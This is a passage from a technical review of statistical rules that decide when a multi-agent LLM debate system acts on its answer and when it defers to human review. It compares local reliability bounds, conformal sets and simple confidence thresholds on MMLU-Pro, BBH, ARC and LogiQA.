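| β | Threshold for acting | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC-Challenge | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 29.8% (98.0%) | 74.9% (98.5%) | None | None |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 48.8% (96.8%) | 80.3% (97.5%) | 74.4% (96.9%) | None |
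| 0.30 | 0.75 | 64.1% (95.2%) | 84.0% (96.7%) | 97.3% (96.1%) | 22.2% (89.5%) |

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains difficult reasoning tasks, and ARC-Challenge (ARC) contains school science questions. The rule evidently picks out reliable answers. On BBH at β = 0.15, it automated three-quarters of the cases and acted wrongly in 1.1% of all cases. Acting on every answer from the fourth round would have led to wrong actions in about 8.3% of all cases.

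ARC is the easiest of the four benchmarks, with a final-round error of 4.5%, yet the system acted on none of its cases at β = 0.15. The threshold at a given budget is the same for every benchmark, in this case 0.90, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' explanation that ARC's low error makes the threshold very high at small budgets. More likely, ARC's errors are hard to separate from its right answers. At β = 0.20, about 3% of the answers on which the system acted were wrong, whereas at β = 0.15 no more than 12 of the 512 neighbours, or 2.3%, can be wrong.

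The observed wrong-action rates were always far below the budget. On MMLU-Pro at β = 0.15, the rate was 0.6%, one twenty-fifth of the budget. This is consistent with the guarantee but hardly tests it, because the rate could stay below 15% even if the bias allowance were much too small or ε_act were several times too low. The budget is also a poor predictor of the actual rate. An operator who wants a wrong-action rate of 0.6% cannot declare that as the budget, and has to find by experiment that declaring 15% happens to achieve it.

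A budget is also of little use if a system that never defers would meet it. Acting on every answer from the fourth round led to wrong actions in 8.3% of BBH cases and 4.5% of ARC cases. Both rates are below 12.65%, the smallest budget at which the rule can act with these settings. On these two benchmarks, the rule therefore cannot give a stricter guarantee than measuring the error rate of the final answers and acting on all of them.

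On MMLU-Pro, the final-round error was 15.7%, so always acting would slightly exceed a budget of 0.15. Deferring only the few cases on which the agents still disagree would nearly be enough to meet that budget, since about 14% of the questions in the other AWS paper ended in wrong consensus. On LogiQA, always acting is wrong 24.2% of the time. With a budget equal to that rate, the system acted on 7.2% of cases, and its wrong-action rate was 0.6%.

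### Budgets chosen from training data

Wang and colleagues do not use fixed budgets for their main results, because a budget of 0.10 is generous for ARC and very strict for a harder benchmark. They set each benchmark's budget to a multiple of its final-round error:

β = λ × final-round error

To choose the multiplier, λ, they split the training half of the data into two parts. They calibrate the rule on one part, test it on the other with multipliers from 0.25 to 5.00, and select the multiplier that automates the most cases while keeping the observed wrong-action rate at or below 10% of the budget.

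| Benchmark | Error if always acting | Average selected β | Automation rate | Acted-on accuracy | Wrong-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 0.38 | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| BBH | 8% | 0.33 | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| ARC | 5% | 0.22 | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 0.31 | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |

All four selected budgets are larger than the error rate of a system that always acts. On MMLU-Pro, the guarantee allows wrong actions on 38% of cases, while a system that always acts would be wrong on 16%. The corresponding guarantee for accuracy on the cases where the system acts is about 61%, far below the observed 93.9%, so the guarantee does not explain the system's useful performance.

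The paper's abstract highlights that the method uses only 9% to 12% of its budget on these benchmarks. This result follows largely from the selection procedure, which picks a budget only if the system uses at most 10% of it on training data. The test results mainly show that this ratio carries over to new cases from the same benchmark.

The 10% condition also affects the system's behavior more than the guarantee does. At 5%, the system acted on 32.6% of MMLU-Pro cases and was right in 97.9% of them. At 20%, it acted on 93.6% and was right in 86.6%. In their ICML summary, Wang and colleagues describe their contribution as converting a user-declared budget into a rule for acting before deployment. In the main experiments, however, a search over training data sets β instead of a user, and the effective target is a wrong-action rate of about a tenth of β.

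The selected budgets also vary between splits. On MMLU-Pro, the multiplier ranged from 1.75 to 3.25, which corresponds to budgets of about 0.27 to 0.51. On BBH, the median multiplier was 5.00, the highest value tested, so a wider search might have selected larger budgets. In three of ARC's ten splits, no multiplier met the condition.

A user can look at the calibration data before choosing β without invalidating the guarantee. The 12 reliability bounds do not depend on β, and the proof shows that they all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is still only as strict as the chosen budget.

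A search that minimized average cost would choose different budgets. If a wrong action costs 50 and a review costs 5, as in the earlier examples, the average cost per case on MMLU-Pro is 3.81 at β = 0.15, 3.25 at β = 0.25 and 3.65 at the selected budgets. At these costs, automating as many cases as the 10% condition allows therefore automates too many. An operator who knows the costs would do better to minimize average cost on training cases and then check the wrong-action rate on fresh ones.

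### Why no test can confirm the bias allowance

The bias allowance has to limit how much reliability can change within a neighbourhood. To set it, Wang and colleagues fit a generalized additive model to the fifth of the training data that they keep out of the neighbour search. The model predicts whether the leading answer is right by adding together smooth curves, one for each number in the state. The allowance for a given radius is the largest difference in predicted reliability between any two cases within that distance of each other.

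This works only if the fitted curves capture the real changes in reliability. Suppose most debates with a pooled probability near 0.97 are right 98% of the time, but a narrow range of states contains misleading questions on which the agents are right 60% of the time. Smooth curves could show almost no drop in that range. The neighbourhood of a misleading case would then consist mostly of reliable debates, and the bias allowance would be much too small.

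Collecting more data does not remove the need for an assumption of this kind. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome that are valid for any data distribution. If no exact input value ever repeats, such an interval that contains the true probability 95% of the time must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. If answers are right 90% of the time in every state, the interval must therefore include 0 in at least half of cases, however large the sample.

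When no state repeats, the data cannot show whether acting is right 90% of the time in every state, or always right in 90% of states and always wrong in the rest. A useful lower bound has to assume that the second possibility is false, and the bias allowance builds in that assumption.

Repeated states make the problem easier. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that narrow intervals are possible without smoothness assumptions when the number of distinct values (M) is much smaller than the square of the sample size (n). If agents state whole percentages, a debate has a limited number of possible states, so it may meet this condition. But the best achievable width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With 1,000 states and 3,300 cases, this is about 0.1 before any constants, which is large for a system that needs to distinguish 90% reliability from 98%. The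 guarantee would also hold only on average across states.

Using vote shares instead would leave only three states, so an operator could measure the accuracy of each one directly, with no bias allowance. But the system could no longer distinguish a confident consensus from a hesitant one.

Genovese and Wasserman similarly found, in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, that the width of a valid band around a curve fitted to noisy data depends on the roughest curve one is willing to consider possible. Because such assumptions are hard to check, they call the resulting widths "essentially arbitrary". In the debate experiments, replacing the smooth curves with a step function raised the first-round allowance at a distance of 0.05 from 0.122 to 0.285 and reduced automation on MMLU-Pro at β = 0.15 from 29.8% to 21.8%. The wrong-action rate was below 1% with either method, so the results don't show which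 allowance was closer to the truth.

Wang and colleagues tested the bias allowance by doubling it. At β = 0.15, automation fell only from 29.8% to 27.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 74.9% to 72.3% on BBH, and wrong actions barely changed. The test does not support their conclusion that the original allowance was already larger than necessary. A case qualifies for automation at this budget only if its allowance is below 0.0235, so it still qualifies after doubling only if its original allowance was below 0.012. Most of the automated cases therefore had an allowance close to zero, and doubling it made little difference. The result would have been the same if the true bias in those cases had been 0.05.

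These tiny allowances probably arise when hundreds of calibration debates have almost the same state, for instance because all three agents were nearly certain. If so, the smoothness assumption matters little at β = 0.15, because the neighbours are nearly exact matches. It matters more at the larger selected budgets, where the system also acts on debates with fewer close neighbours. Removing the bias allowance there raised automation on MMLU-Pro from 71.1% to 84.3% and the wrong-action rate from 4.4% to 8.1%.

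A second test checks the allowance against pairs of held-out cases and finds no violations in any distance range. However, it appears to compare reliabilities after smoothing, since comparing single right and wrong answers would produce differences of 0 or 1 at any distance. If so, the test would also miss a narrow dip that the curves missed. According to the paper's analysis, the allowance is sure to be large enough if two kinds of estimation error add up to zero or less. Neither can be negative, so both would have to be zero, which the paper acknowledges is not guaranteed with a finite sample.

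Wang and colleagues call these tests falsification checks. Failing one would show that the allowance is too small, but passing them all does not prove that it is large enough. The paper also shows that the possibility of an assumption failing raises the wrong-action limit by at most the probability of that failure, which it calls graceful degradation. This result has limited use because nobody knows that probability, and the formula adds 1 to the limit if the allowance is definitely too small anywhere in the region where the system acts.

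### What the state leaves out

The remaining assumption, that ε_act covers whatever the two-number state omits, cannot hold literally for exam questions. A full transcript identifies the question, which has one fixed answer, so the probability that the leading answer is right given the transcript is either 1 or 0. When the system acts on a wrong answer in a state with 90% reliability, conditioning on the transcript lowers that probability by 0.90, not 0.02.

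The proof can use a weaker assumption, that knowing the earlier states would not lower the probability by more than ε_act. This is enough because the system decides when to stop using only the calibration data and the sequence of states, never the transcript. Under this assumption, ε_act mainly covers the survivor effect, which makes the questions still open in later rounds harder than average.

Suppose 1,000 calibration debates reach the same highly confident state in the third round. Of these, 900 were already confident earlier, and 873 of them are right. The other 100 became confident only after a dispute, and 80 of them are right. The neighbour search estimates the combined accuracy, which is 95.3%. But a live system would already have acted on debates like the first 900, so only debates like the other 100 would reach this state, and those are right 80% of the time. The gap between the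 two accuracies is 0.153, more than seven times the 0.02 set aside for it.

The real gap may be much smaller, but the main test of ε_act cannot measure it. Wang and colleagues compare two models that predict correctness. One uses the usual two numbers, the highest pooled probability and its lead over the second-highest, and the other also uses the second-highest probability and the entropy. The second-highest probability adds no information because it equals the highest minus the lead, so the test shows only whether the current round's entropy improves the prediction. Neither model uses earlier rounds, so an error caused by ignoring them would affect both equally.

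In the MMLU-Pro cases where the system acted at β = 0.15, the simpler model's prediction exceeded the richer model's by an average of 0.000 and a maximum of 0.021. The maximum is slightly above the 0.02 reserve, although the paper's summary lists the result as 0. One appendix defines the gap the other way round, as how far the richer model's prediction exceeds the simpler model's. That would measure excessive caution, which cannot cause extra wrong actions.

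Adding more numbers to the state makes the neighbours less similar, which can reduce automation. On MMLU-Pro at β = 0.15, automation fell from 29.8% with the usual state to 26.5% with all four numbers. Adding only the redundant second-highest probability reduced it to 28.3%. With the highest pooled probability alone, automation was 30.7% and the wrong-action rate was 0.7%, compared with 0.6% for the usual state. The lead therefore seems to contribute very little, and a number from an earlier round might be more useful in its place.

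A more direct test would run the whole rule on separate cases and compare the accuracy of its actions in each round with the reliability the bounds are meant to guarantee. Wang and colleagues mention checking accuracy by stopping round, but they report figures only by subject or task. A small overall error rate could therefore hide a much higher one among the few cases where the system acts only in late rounds.

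The operator can also avoid the problem by acting only after the fourth round. The system then observes every case that reaches a given state, so there is no survivor effect and no need for ε_act. With three checks instead of 12, the smallest workable budget also falls from 0.1265 to about 0.097, even with Hoeffding's inequality. In the main experiments, a final-round version with the usual settings acted on 69.1% of MMLU-Pro cases and was right in 94.4% of those, while the version that could stop early acted on 71.1% and was right in 93.9% of those. However, the final-round version must run four rounds on every question, whereas the early-stopping version averaged 2.2.

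## Whether simple confidence thresholds do as well

Prediction sets and local reliability bounds take several steps to turn a debate's pooled probabilities into a decision. A much simpler rule is to act whenever the highest pooled probability reaches a cutoff such as 0.95. Both debate papers compare their methods with such rules, and in the most direct comparisons the simple rules do about as well.

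### Scores and cutoffs

A threshold rule needs a score for how much to trust the current answer and a cutoff at which the system acts. The operator can choose the two separately.

The simplest score is the highest pooled probability. Another is the entropy of the pooled probabilities, with the system acting when entropy is low. The two usually agree, but entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. After the third round of the falling-stone debate, "2 seconds" had 0.94 and "4 seconds" had 0.04. If the other two options had 0.01 each, the entropy was about 0.28. If "4 seconds" had instead had all of the remaining 0.06, the entropy would have been 0.23. A system using an entropy rule therefore acts more readily when the remaining probability is on a single rival than when the same amount is spread over several.

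Isotonic recalibration fits a non-decreasing curve to past cases, which might change a pooled probability of 0.94 to 0.80. This makes the probability usable in Chow's cost rule. But recalibration cannot reverse the order of two cases, so within one round a cutoff on the recalibrated probability is equivalent to some cutoff on the original one, apart from ties. A learned classifier can change the order because it combines several features. The one in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* applies boosted decision trees to five features of the debate and then recalibrates the result.

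| Rule | What the operator tunes on past cases | Guarantee for new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Nothing | None |
| Tuned probability or entropy threshold | The cutoff | None |
| Isotonic recalibration | A curve, then the cutoff | None |
| Learned classifier | A model of correctness, then the cutoff | None |
| Selective prediction with a risk limit | The cutoff, using an upper limit on errors | Acted-on error rate stays below the limit for most calibration sets |
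| Conformal risk control | The cutoff, using an adjusted average loss | Expected loss stays below the limit, averaged over calibration sets |

The last two rows are ways of setting a cutoff, and they work with any of the scores above them.

### Flagging wrong consensus

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues tested three threshold rules on the MMLU-Pro questions that ended in unanimous agreement. One used a fixed cutoff of 0.95. The other two used a cutoff on the highest pooled probability or on entropy, tuned separately for each subject and round. The tuning picked the cutoff that acted on the most calibration cases while keeping at least 95% of those answers right. These are the fourth-round results, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages:

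| Rule | Wrong consensus flagged (of 586) | Correct consensus flagged (of 3,434) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets, α = 0.05 | 480 (81.9%) | 1,097 (31.9%) |
| Fixed 0.95 threshold | 465 (79.4%) | 921 (26.8%) |
| Tuned probability threshold | 467 (79.7%) | 1,149 (33.5%) |
| Tuned entropy threshold | 469 (80.0%) | 1,207 (35.1%) |

The prediction sets flagged 15 more errors than the fixed threshold, but also 176 more correct answers. If a wrong action costs 50 and a review costs 5, as in the earlier examples, catching the 15 errors saves 750 and the 191 additional reviews cost 955. The fixed threshold is slightly cheaper, although it used no calibration data. The sets would be cheaper if a review cost less than about 3.9.

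The results are similar because the rules use nearly the same information. The leader's pooled probability is nearly always lower when the runner-up's is high. In physics, for example, a second option enters the set when its pooled probability reaches 0.027, which is possible only if the leader's is 0.973 or below.

The rules differ more within individual subjects. In mathematics, the fixed threshold flagged 21 of the 35 wrong agreements, while the sets flagged 4. The threshold also sent 36 more correct answers to review than the sets did, which is worthwhile at the costs above. In law, the sets flagged 158 of the 162 wrong agreements and the fixed threshold flagged 143, but the sets also flagged 330 of the 344 correct ones, compared with 259 for the threshold. In health, the tuned entropy rule flagged every wrong agreement but also 97.0% of the correct ones. In chemistry, it flagged only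 61.9% of the wrong agreements, compared with 82.5% for the sets.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that simple thresholds flag about as many of the cases where agents agree on a wrong answer as prediction sets do. They argue for prediction sets because these offer a coverage guarantee and a list of candidate answers.

### Acting on the same share of cases

A rule that defers more often will usually look more accurate, so a fair comparison has to hold the automation rate constant. Wang and colleagues did this for the local bound on four benchmarks. They measured the share of test cases on which it acted, tuned each competing method's cutoff on the training half to act on about the same share, and compared accuracy on the test half.

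| Benchmark | Automation rate of local bound | Accuracy, local bound | Accuracy, tuned threshold | Accuracy, learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 27.9% | 88.9% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.1% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| ARC | 75.5% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| BBH | 84.4% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The largest gap is 1.6 percentage points, in favor of the learned classifier on LogiQA. On ARC, the classifier acted on 85.3% of cases, almost ten points more than the local bound, so the two rates were not closely matched. It lost only 0.3 points of accuracy.

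The procedure may have helped the rival methods slightly. According to the appendix, when cutoffs tied, the one with the fewest wrong actions on the test data was chosen, although the same paragraph states that no test result influenced the choice. This should make little difference, because the tied cutoffs were tuned to the same automation rate.

A plain threshold can match the local bound because the bound behaves much like one. If answers with higher pooled probabilities are more often right, requiring a minimum reliability amounts to requiring a minimum pooled probability. The paper's test of different debate states supports this, since the local bound worked just as well when its state contained only the highest pooled probability.

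The results of the two papers also line up. On MMLU-Pro, three quite different rules reached almost the same point:

| Rule | Automation rate | Acted-on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.95 threshold, fourth round only | 63.3% | 95.4% |
| First one-answer set, α = 0.05 | 63.3% | 94.8% |
| Local bound, β = 0.30 | 64.1% | 95.2% |

The papers report different length limits for the agents' responses, so the debates were probably not identical, and differences of less than a point mean little. The fixed threshold in this table also needs all four rounds, while the other two rules can stop early.

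### Why the main results table looks different

The main table in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* is much more favorable to the local bound. On MMLU-Pro, the bound led to wrong actions in 4.4% of cases, compared with 14.6% to 20.1% for the four rules the paper classes as risk-control methods: selective prediction, conformal risk control, isotonic recalibration and the learned classifier.

Most of the gap comes from how Wang and colleagues tuned each rule. They set the other rules' cutoffs to automate as many training cases as possible while keeping the wrong-action rate within the budget, β. For the local bound, they capped that rate at a tenth of β. In an appendix, they describe the criterion for the other rules as "matching our rule for fairness", although it allows ten times as many wrong actions.

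Each error budget was also higher than the error rate of a system that always acts, so the budgets were too large to limit the rivals. A rule can automate the most cases within such a budget by acting on all of them. On MMLU-Pro, the four rules acted on between 97.3% and 100% of cases, mostly in the first round.

The paper's explanation is that these rules cannot turn a declared budget into an automation level without a separate search for each task. But they did turn the budget into an automation level, since it permitted full automation and they produced nearly that.

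The two rules compare more evenly at a fixed error budget of 0.15. Selective prediction acted on 97.3% of MMLU-Pro cases and was wrong on 14.5% of all cases, just within the budget. On ARC it acted on every case and was wrong on 4.3%. The local bound acted on 29.8% of MMLU-Pro cases and none of the ARC cases. At the usual costs, selective prediction has a higher average cost per case than the local bound on MMLU-Pro (7.4 versus 3.8) but a lower one on ARC (2.2 versus 5.0). Neither rule uses the costs to decide when to act, so each can be far from the lowest-cost choice.

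The row for the fixed 0.90 threshold has a different problem because, as noted earlier, its automation and wrong-action rates do not match. On LogiQA, acting on 33.3% of cases with 76.0% accuracy would produce wrong actions on 8.0% of all cases, but the table lists 24.0%. The scoring probably used final-round answers wherever the rule had not acted, although the paper's text does not mention this fallback.

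Another competing method, a logistic regression on the debate state, has the same reported automation rate, accuracy and wrong-action rate for LogiQA as for MMLU-Pro. This must be a mistake, because the figures imply correct actions on 80.8% of LogiQA questions, and even an ideal rule that always stopped at a correct answer could act on only 78.6%.

If the 0.90 threshold's deferrals had counted as deferrals, its wrong-action rate on MMLU-Pro would probably have been a little over 4%, instead of the listed 15.5%. It acted on 69.8% of cases there, and in the matched comparison, a threshold tuned to act on 71.4% was right in 93.8% of the cases it acted on. On the other three benchmarks, the 0.90 threshold acted on somewhat more cases than the local bound (33.3% on LogiQA, 83.0% on ARC and 87.1% on BBH). Without tuning, it therefore came fairly close to the operating points that the local bound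 reached after a search for each benchmark.

### Conformal risk control for a threshold

None of the thresholds in the two direct comparisons came with a guarantee, but that is a matter of how the operator sets the cutoff. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) generalizes conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses. For act-or-defer decisions, a case's loss can be 1 if the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. For one round chosen in advance, the operator finds the lowest cutoff that satisfies

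(wrong actions in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ β

where n is the number of calibration cases. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the new case is an error. With 4,156 calibration cases and a budget of 5%, the cutoff may produce up to 206 wrong actions. The expected wrong-action rate on new cases is then at most 5%. As with coverage, the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* averages over calibration sets as well as new cases.

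The proof requires that raising the cutoff never increase the loss on any case. This holds within a single round, because a higher cutoff can only turn an action into a deferral, but it can fail in a live debate. Suppose the correct answer leads with 0.91 in the second round, but the agents then switch to a wrong answer that reaches 0.96 in the fourth. Raising the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.95 would replace a correct action with a wrong one.

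*Conformal Risk Control* proves that the guarantee can fail by an arbitrarily large amount for losses of this kind. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes how to fix this by assigning each case the worst loss it would have at the current cutoff or any higher one. The case above would then count as an error at 0.90 as well. The fix restores the guarantee but makes the rule more cautious if agents often switch from right answers to wrong ones.

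*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the proof into two steps. First, a loss that never increases makes the choice of cutoff stable, meaning roughly that including the new case in the calibration data would not make the outcome worse. Second, stability controls the risk, so a procedure that is stable for some other reason can control it too.

### A binomial bound, with numbers

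A binomial bound handles early stopping more simply, because it can apply to the wrong actions that a whole rule takes when run live, as in the earlier engineering and mathematics examples.

Suppose a threshold fixed beforehand leads to 185 wrong actions in 4,156 cases, or 4.45%, the matched threshold's rate on MMLU-Pro. The bound is the highest true rate at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing 185 or fewer wrong actions. Here it is about 5.0%, so the operator can state with 95% confidence that the rule acts wrongly on at most 5.0% of cases from the same source.

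The local bound's budget was 38% at almost the same automation rate and accuracy. The binomial bound is more than seven times as strict and needs neither a bias allowance nor a reserve for what the debate state leaves out, but it assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same source.

The same method gives an upper limit on the error rate among the cases acted on. If 2,967 of the 4,156 cases passed the threshold, the 185 errors give an observed rate of 6.2% and an upper limit of about 7.0%. The operator can therefore promise at least 93% accuracy on those cases, compared with the local bound's guarantee of about 61% at its selected budget.

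Choosing the threshold on the same cases used to compute the bound weakens the bound, because the lowest observed error rate may be partly due to luck. If the operator picks from 200 possible thresholds, the bound has to hold for all of them. Dividing the 5% chance of failure by 200 accounts for this and raises the limit on wrong actions only slightly, from 5.0% to about 5.7%.

The procedure in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) finds a cutoff by binary search, which needs only 13 checks for 4,156 cases, and limits the error rate on acted-on cases with the same kind of binomial bound. *Learn then Test* (2021) is more general. For each candidate setting, the operator tests the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit, and may use any setting for which that hypothesis is rejected after a correction for the number of tests. The method does not require the loss to fall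 as the cutoff rises, so it would also allow a different cutoff in each round.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer* cites this literature for its selective prediction baseline, but according to its appendix, tuning required only that the observed wrong-action rate on training cases stay within the budget. The experiments therefore did not test the version of selective prediction that has a guarantee.

### Tuned thresholds without a guarantee

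A confidence cutoff tuned without such a bound misses its target surprisingly often. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studied language models that judge which of two summaries people would prefer. A judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is high enough, and the aim is for at least 90% of these verdicts to agree with people's preferences.

They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 calibration cases each time. When they set GPT-4-turbo's cutoff to the lowest value that met the target on the calibration cases, it met the target on the test cases in only 47.5% of the runs. A result of about half is expected because the tuning stops as soon as the calibration error is within the limit, so the true error is roughly as likely to be above the limit as below it. Setting the cutoff to 0.90, as if the judge's confidence were accurate, met the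 target in 42.0% of the runs.

The tuned thresholds in the debate experiments appear to have the same weakness. When the tuned probability rule acted on unanimous fourth-round answers, accuracy reached the 95% target in engineering, chemistry, mathematics and psychology. It fell short in physics, economics, health and law, though the rule acted on only 48 such answers in health and 11 in law.

Jung and colleagues add an exact binomial bound and test cutoffs in a fixed order, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first one that fails. The fixed order means they don't need to correct for the number of cutoffs. In their full system, a small model handles each case first, and a larger model takes over only if the small one is not confident enough. This system met the target in 90.8% of the runs, in line with the 90% that the method was set to guarantee.

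It gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4-turbo using the cutoff without a guarantee. The two setups differ in their models as well as their calibration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound. But it shows that a threshold system can have a guarantee and still automate a similar share of cases.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes an even simpler check. The system answers each of 50 to 100 questions several times, and a person marks the most frequent answer to each question right or wrong. The "reliability level" is the number of right answers divided by one more than the number of questions, so 95 right out of 100 gives 95/101, or 94.1%. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 66.5% on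 MMLU.

This figure measures a system's average performance on a task and does not identify which cases to defer. It is also less certain than the word "guarantee" suggests. Averaged over many samples, it is slightly below the true accuracy, but it can exceed the true accuracy in a single lucky sample. With 95 right answers out of 100, a binomial bound shows with 95% confidence only that the true accuracy is at least 89.8%. Still, this kind of check is sometimes all an operator needs. On ARC, for example, a system could act on every final answer and stay well within a 15% budget.

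### What the longer methods add

Wang and colleagues also defend the local bound by arguing that it fixes an operating point in advance from a declared budget, whereas a threshold needs a search for each task. But Jung and colleagues' procedure lets the user declare an error limit and a confidence level, then sets the threshold from calibration data. In the main debate experiments, the local bound's budget also came from a search on each benchmark's training data.

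The candidate set shows a reviewer which other answers are plausible, which a threshold alone does not do. An operator could still use a threshold to decide when the system acts, and attach a conformal set to each deferred case.

The local bound is also meant to give an estimate for cases like the one at hand, which an average over all acted-on cases cannot provide. On MMLU-Pro, moving from β = 0.30 to the selected budgets raised the automation rate from 64.1% to 71.1% and the wrong-action rate from 3.1% to 4.4%. Nearly one in five of the additional answers was therefore wrong, so at the usual costs those cases should have gone to a reviewer, even though accuracy over all acted-on cases was still 93.9%.

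A threshold can have the same problem even when the answers above it are accurate on average. To detect this, the operator has to check the cases just above the cutoff. If 60 of the 300 calibration answers that scored between 0.90 and 0.92 were wrong, a cutoff of 0.90 is too low at these costs, however accurate the answers above 0.92 are.

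## When calibration cases do not represent the new case

Both AWS papers calibrate and test on random halves of the same benchmark, with the same agents, so the test cases resemble the calibration cases. In a deployed system, users may start asking about other topics, one of the models may change, or someone may tamper with an agent.

### A changed mix of questions

An operator who handles only mathematics and law questions might act when the fourth-round pooled probability is at least 0.95. On the test questions in *From Debate to Decision*, this operator would have acted on 605 of 676 mathematics questions, with 14 errors, and on 104 of 551 law questions, with 19 errors. The table compares that mix of questions with one that is 90% law, assuming the agents' performance within each subject stays the same.

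| | Original mix (45% law) | New mix (90% law) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 57.8% | 25.9% |
| Acted-on accuracy | 95.3% | 87.2% |
| Wrong-action rate | 2.7% | 3.3% |

Exchangeability fails here because a new case is much more likely than a calibration case to be about law. The operator would see the automation rate fall by more than half and could easily mistake this for harmless caution. The wrong-action rate hardly changes because the system acts less often, but the error rate among the answers it acts on nearly triples. If a wrong action costs 50 and a review costs 5, as in the earlier examples, the average cost per case rises from about 3.5 to 5.4, which is more than the 5 per case it would cost to review everything.

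Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in the mix of questions. It weights each calibration case by the frequency of its type among the new questions divided by that type's frequency in the calibration set. Suppose 1,000 calibration cases are 80% mathematics and 20% law, and the new questions have the opposite mix. Each mathematics case gets a weight of 0.25 and each law case a weight of 4, so the 200 law cases carry 80% of the total weight. This weighting reduces precision. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to only about 308 unweighted ones.

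If nobody has labelled the questions by topic, software has to estimate the weights. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this with embeddings, which are numerical representations of the prompts' meaning, and reports consistently better coverage than the standard method under shifts on the MMLU benchmark. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) instead uses a classifier that estimates which group a case belongs to. Its coverage proofs require the classifier's probabilities to be accurate in a strong sense, so the classifier must itself be well calibrated. In its test on LLM hallucination detection, both methods came close to the target on average, but the standard one varied more.

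Weighting requires a sample of new questions but not their answers. It assumes that the agents respond to any given question as they did during calibration.

### A changed model or prompt

Replacing a model breaks that assumption even if the questions stay the same, because the probability of a correct answer to a given question changes. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, call this kind of change a score-mechanism shift. Weighting cannot help, since every question is as common as before and gets a weight of 1.

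Results from the second trio of agents in *From Debate to Decision*, which has Nova Pro in place of Qwen-3 32B, show roughly how large the effect is. The table gives the minimum pooled probability an option needed to stay in the fourth-round set at α = 0.05.

| Subject | Original trio | Trio with Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Chemistry | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Law | 0.003 | 0.010 |
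| Physics | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| Mathematics | 0.260 | 0.298 |

An operator who switched models but kept the old cutoffs would exclude too many correct answers in engineering and chemistry. In law and physics, the sets would keep more options than necessary and cause needless deferrals. These differences are modest and some may be due to chance, but only one agent in three changed.

The decision rule would not detect the switch to the new model. A more confident model would raise the automation rate whether or not it was more accurate. This is easy to fix because the calibration questions already have known answers, so the operator only has to rerun the debates. The main risk is that the new model was trained on those questions, which would make it look more reliable than it is.

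### A subgroup unlike the average

A rule can also fail for one group of cases even when every average meets its target. This violates no assumption of the coverage theorem, which gives no guarantee for individual groups. For the local reliability bound, such a failure can mean that debates with the same two-number state are less reliable in one group than in another, so neighbours from other groups are a misleading guide to that group's reliability.

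Wang and colleagues tested subgroups in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* by calculating a new budget for each one. They multiplied the group's own final-round error by the multiplier selected for the whole benchmark, about 2.4 for MMLU-Pro and 4.1 for BBH. A selection of the results follows, with the threshold for acting that each budget implies:

| Group | β | Reliability bound needed | Automation rate | Reported acted-on accuracy |
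|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0% | None |
| Chemistry | 0.29 | 0.76 | 77.8% | 97.0% |
| Health | 0.47 | 0.58 | 61.2% | 90.4% |
| Law | 0.80 | 0.25 | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| BBH, date understanding | 0.27 | 0.78 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| BBH, movie recommendation | 0.97 | 0.08 | 100% | 72.6% |
| BBH, tracking five shuffled objects | 0.00 | Above 1 | 0% | None |

The system deferred every mathematics question, although the agents' final answers are right about 94% of the time, and acted on three-quarters of the law questions, with 73.0% accuracy. Both choices were wrong at the usual costs, because a review costs 5, while acting on every mathematics answer would cost about 2.9 per question and each action in law cost an average of 13.5. On BBH, the system deferred everything in six subtasks where the agents almost never erred. For a subtask on translation errors, the formula produced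 a budget of 1.19, although a limit on a probability cannot exceed 1, and the system acted on every case.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results in law and three BBH subtasks to the two-number state, which they think predicts correctness less well in those groups. The budgets are a simpler explanation. They rise in proportion to a group's error rate, so they are most permissive where the agents are least reliable. A rule that requires a reliability bound of only 0.25 will act on most law answers, however well the state predicts correctness.

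The 47.6% accuracy reported for date understanding is probably a reporting error. The paper also states that wrong actions used 8.4% of this subtask's budget of 0.27, which means the system acted wrongly on about 2.3% of cases. Since it acted on 47.6% of cases, its accuracy on those cases must have been about 95%. All the numbers fit if the system deferred every case in five of the ten random splits, acted on 95.2% of cases with 95.2% accuracy in the other five, and had its accuracy counted as zero in the splits where it deferred everything. The law figures are consistent, because a 27% error rate on 74.3% of cases matches the reported use of the budget.

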